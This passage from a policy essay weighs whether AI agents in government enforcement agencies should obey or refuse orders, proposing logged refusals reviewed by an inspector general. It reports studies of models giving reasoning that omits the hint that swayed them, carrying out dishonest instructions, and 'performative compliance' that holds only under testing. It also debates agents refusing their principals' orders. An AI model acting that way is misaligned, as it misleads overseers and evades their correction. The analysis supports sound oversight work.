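If the inspectorate replaces the officials with agents that always obey and keeps 20 human supervisors, each with the same 0.5% chance of objecting as the officials had, the chance that at least one person objects falls to 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. The calculation overstates the protection human staff provide, because people watch one another and a whole office can stay silent. Still, a small chance of objection per person provides real protection only when there are many people.

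An AI agent could itself object to a minister's order. If its training leads it to refuse, nearly all of its copies will refuse too, so the minister can't have the order carried out by reassigning the work to a more compliant colleague.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An agent's written reasons are useful to an inspector only if they describe what influenced the result. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

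Both models are now old, and exam questions are very different from enforcement files, but the experiment shows that a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out a decisive factor. In the labour inspectorate, a note about an employer's political donations might influence an agent's decision, and the agent might then attribute the decision only to weak evidence.

People do this too, sometimes without realising it. But an inspector can rerun an agent, as she can a scoring model. Suppose she gives it the same complaint 200 times, half of them with a sentence about the employer's donations to the governor. The agent recommends an investigation in 62 of the 100 runs without the sentence and 41 of the 100 with it. The difference is 21 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error is

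1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points either way. The sentence therefore almost certainly matters, whatever the agent's explanations contain. For this test she needs the same version of the model and the same instructions, and developers regularly retire old versions. An agency that wants its agents' decisions to remain testable would have to arrange for access to them in its contract.

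### How people and models handled dishonest instructions

The calculation about a thousand officials assumed that some people refuse bad orders. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested how often people and language models refuse such orders.

Their early experiments studied the people giving the orders. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent per point reported, so they could make more money by lying. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Others instructed a simple program to report for them. When they had to write an explicit rule for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose a set of example reports to train the program on, about half did. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and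 "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

Köbis and colleagues think that the dial let people get the program to cheat without spelling out the lie. This result is uncomfortable for agencies because their heads usually set goals. A minister who would never write "invent debts for people who owe nothing" might be willing to write "maximise recoveries", and an investigator would later find no stronger evidence against the minister than an ambitious target.

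The later experiments compared how people and models carried out instructions. In one, 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language, and 975 others carried them out for a payment that rewarded obedience. GPT-4 received the same instructions, and the researchers later added GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

In the tax experiment, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. They wrote instructions for an agent to declare it for them, and an instruction to declare nothing counted as fully dishonest. Across the tax and die-roll tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, whereas the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and about 95% in the die-roll task.

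The researchers also tried to make the models more honest by adding warnings. A blunt ban on misreporting the specific result worked much better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, and it worked best at the end of the user's instructions. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest model, responded well to every kind of warning, but the three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the user's instructions. An agency could put such bans in its agents' instructions, but this would not help if the dishonest order came from the person who writes those instructions.

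The results for human participants do not apply directly to government officials. The participants were Americans recruited online, with a few cents at stake and no boss. Officials may be more likely to obey because refusing an order could end their careers, but they may also have taken an oath, belong to a union or fear prosecution. In Australia, many temporary workers kept raising debts based on averaged income. They probably believed this was lawful. Most bad enforcement policies come with some assurance that they are lawful, whereas an instruction to lie about a die roll does not.

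It is also unclear how well the results describe the models that agencies could buy in late 2026. Developers have since released much more capable models and changed how they train them. But the experiments give no reason to expect refusals to increase automatically with capability, because the older GPT-4 was the easiest to restrain. An agency would have to test the model it uses, with instructions that resemble its own work.

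### The case for agents that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that governments should use only AI agents that follow the law. Such an agent would be loyal to the people it works for but would refuse to break the law for them. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". It would obey the law only to keep its boss out of trouble, and would break it whenever the boss was likely to benefit and escape punishment.

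Under ordinary agency law, a human employee has no duty to obey an illegal instruction and is personally liable for carrying it out. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have some right to do so, although its extent is unclear. These rules work partly because people fear prison and lawsuits. An AI agent can't go to prison, so the same deterrent would not work on it.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs a daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent running the prison forges the same note, the prisoner can't sue the agent, because the statute applies only to a "person". He can't sue the medical staff either, because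 the agent deceived them. The state may also have immunity, which would leave him with nobody to sue.

A legislature could close this gap by making the state liable for its agents. But the state may be willing to pay, and compensation comes only after the prisoner has lost his sight, whereas a refusal by the agent would have saved it.

Political abuse is a more serious worry. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could build an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Even dictators have so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom might refuse. If obedient AI agents can do their work, a leader has fewer people to persuade or frighten. Enforcement agencies matter because a leader could use audits, inspections and detention against opponents well before attempting anything that looks like a coup.

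Anthropic makes a similar argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It observes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate, and it wants Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Bovens sees many hands as an obstacle to accountability, but Anthropic sees them as a protection because any participant can refuse.

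O’Keefe and colleagues would bar AI agents from sensitive government roles unless someone has demonstrated that the agents reliably follow the law. They don't rule out a complete ban on agents in government, which would avoid the problem, but they think it would mean giving up improvements in public services. A complete ban could also leave officials unable to supervise private companies' AI systems, which may eventually work too fast and too skilfully for unaided people to check.

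Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent will obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail, and that an agent may break the law even when its owner wants it to comply. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during testing but not afterward. An agency could then rely on test results that don't reflect how the agent behaves in use.

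### The case against

An AI agent that refuses to apply an enforcement policy is also exercising discretion, and courts might have even less chance to review its refusal than an official's choice. An agent that read the law as the district judge in *United States v. Texas* did would have refused to apply the 2021 immigration guidelines. Its refusal would have given Texas a result that the Supreme Court said judges could not order, and neither voters nor the Senate would have had any say in the agent's appointment.

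This problem would come up often, because the law mostly leaves enforcement priorities to the agency. An agent that refused only clearly illegal orders would have had no obvious reason to reject the IRS's focus on errors in the earned income tax credit, however unfair the results. An agent that also refused orders it considered wrong but legal might have rejected that focus, but might equally have rejected a decision to concentrate on high earners. Even Robodebt was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. An agent that saw the 2014 legal warning should have refused to average people's income, but by 2017 it would also have seen a government lawyer's opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort.

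OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on this danger. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces people's judgement with its own. The model may raise overlooked consequences and disagree openly, but should generally leave the decision to the person. It must also support human oversight, including attempts to correct it or shut it down. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that if models could choose which instructions deserved obedience, OpenAI would end up ruling on a very broad range of moral questions.

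The objection about power is that an AI agent's reasons for refusing an order come from its training, so a refusal moves some control from the enforcement agency to the company that trained the agent. A minister can argue with a thousand officials who refuse an order, each for their own reasons. But when a thousand copies of an agent refuse, their reasons all come from one developer, which can change them in the next version without asking anyone in government.

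O'Keefe and colleagues share this concern, which is one reason they want agents to follow the law instead of their developers' values. They cite Google's Gemini, which depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and so convinced many people that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. Law has a better claim to authority because people in a republic can vote for their lawmakers. But somebody must still interpret the law for the agent, and developers would again have considerable discretion over the vaguest statutes.

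OpenAI's and Anthropic's published positions are closer than the debate suggests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contained red-line principles against using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version left them unchanged. The highest level of the newer version, which an agency can't override, also puts more emphasis on avoiding violations of applicable laws. Anthropic wants Claude to accept correction and to decline tasks openly instead of sabotaging them. The companies mainly disagree about how to handle orders that fall between unwise and plainly criminal. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

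### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government's dispute with Anthropic shows how the government may respond when a developer insists on limits to how its AI is used. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

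In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

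The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions that the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Neomi Rao agreed with him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

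The case began with contract terms, not with an AI agent refusing an order during a task. The court accepted that a developer's power to change its model can be a security risk under one particular statute, which a tax or labour agency might not be able to use. It did not hold that a government's AI agents must obey every lawful instruction.

Both sides of the refusal debate can cite the case. Critics of refusal can point out that a private company obstructed an elected government that wanted to do things it considered lawful. Supporters can reply that mass surveillance is where a check is most valuable, and that the government tried to remove the check by removing the company. Other developers may conclude that an agent with fewer limits is easier to sell. If so, a safeguard that depends on one company's willingness to refuse will last only until the agency changes supplier.

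An agent that refused only illegal orders would have fitted the Pentagon's demand to use AI for "all lawful purposes" better than Anthropic's two limits did. The dispute would then be over who decides what is lawful. A department's own lawyers usually decide that, and they answer to the people giving the orders.

### Refusals that somebody can review

An agency could reduce the risks of both blind obedience and private vetoes by publishing the grounds on which its AI agents may refuse instructions, logging every refusal and sending disputed instructions to an independent inspector. It could include the grounds in the dossier that Caputo proposes for each system, and give the same public notice when it changes them as when it changes a model.

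In the labour inspectorate, for example, the minister's office might tell the agents to close all complaints against companies that donated to the minister. Each agent would leave those complaints open and cite the published ground that forbids choosing cases by political support. The log would record the instruction, who sent it, when it arrived and which version of the model received it. An inspector general would then have a fixed number of days to uphold the refusal or overrule it in writing. Meanwhile, officials could handle urgent complaints themselves, but would have to sign for what they do.

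The agent only has to stop and report, so a mistaken refusal would usually cause a delay of a few days rather than decide the policy. The inspector's written answer also gives a court or legislature more to examine than most human refusals do.

Too many false alarms could ruin the arrangement. If a thousand copies each handle 50 files a day and wrongly refuse one file in 1,000, the inspector will receive 50 mistaken referrals every day, while an unlawful instruction might arrive once a year. Grouping refusals by instruction would help, because an instruction that affects hundreds of files would then appear as a single entry. The agency could also restrict refusals to a short list of serious grounds and let agents record milder disagreements without stopping work.

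Developers have left some room for such a channel. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to report misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough. But Claude may use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has set up. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to flag disagreements and signs of compromised oversight. In both cases, someone in government would have to create the channel and decide who receives the reports.

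A reporting channel that led only to the head of the agency would warn the person most likely to have given the order being reported. An inspector general would be a better recipient, although the President can dismiss many federal inspectors general. Sending a copy of each serious referral to GAO or a congressional committee would make the referral harder to suppress, and the most sensitive details of an investigation could stay in a sealed annex.

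Congress could require these safeguards in any AI agent used for federal enforcement, so that an agency could not escape them by switching suppliers. An agency might still run an older or modified model without telling anyone, and inspectors would need access to its computers to find out.

Refusals would also do little about cases that an agency never pursues, because an agent can refuse only when someone asks it to act. A minister who wants to protect a friend's company can keep complaints about it from reaching the agents.
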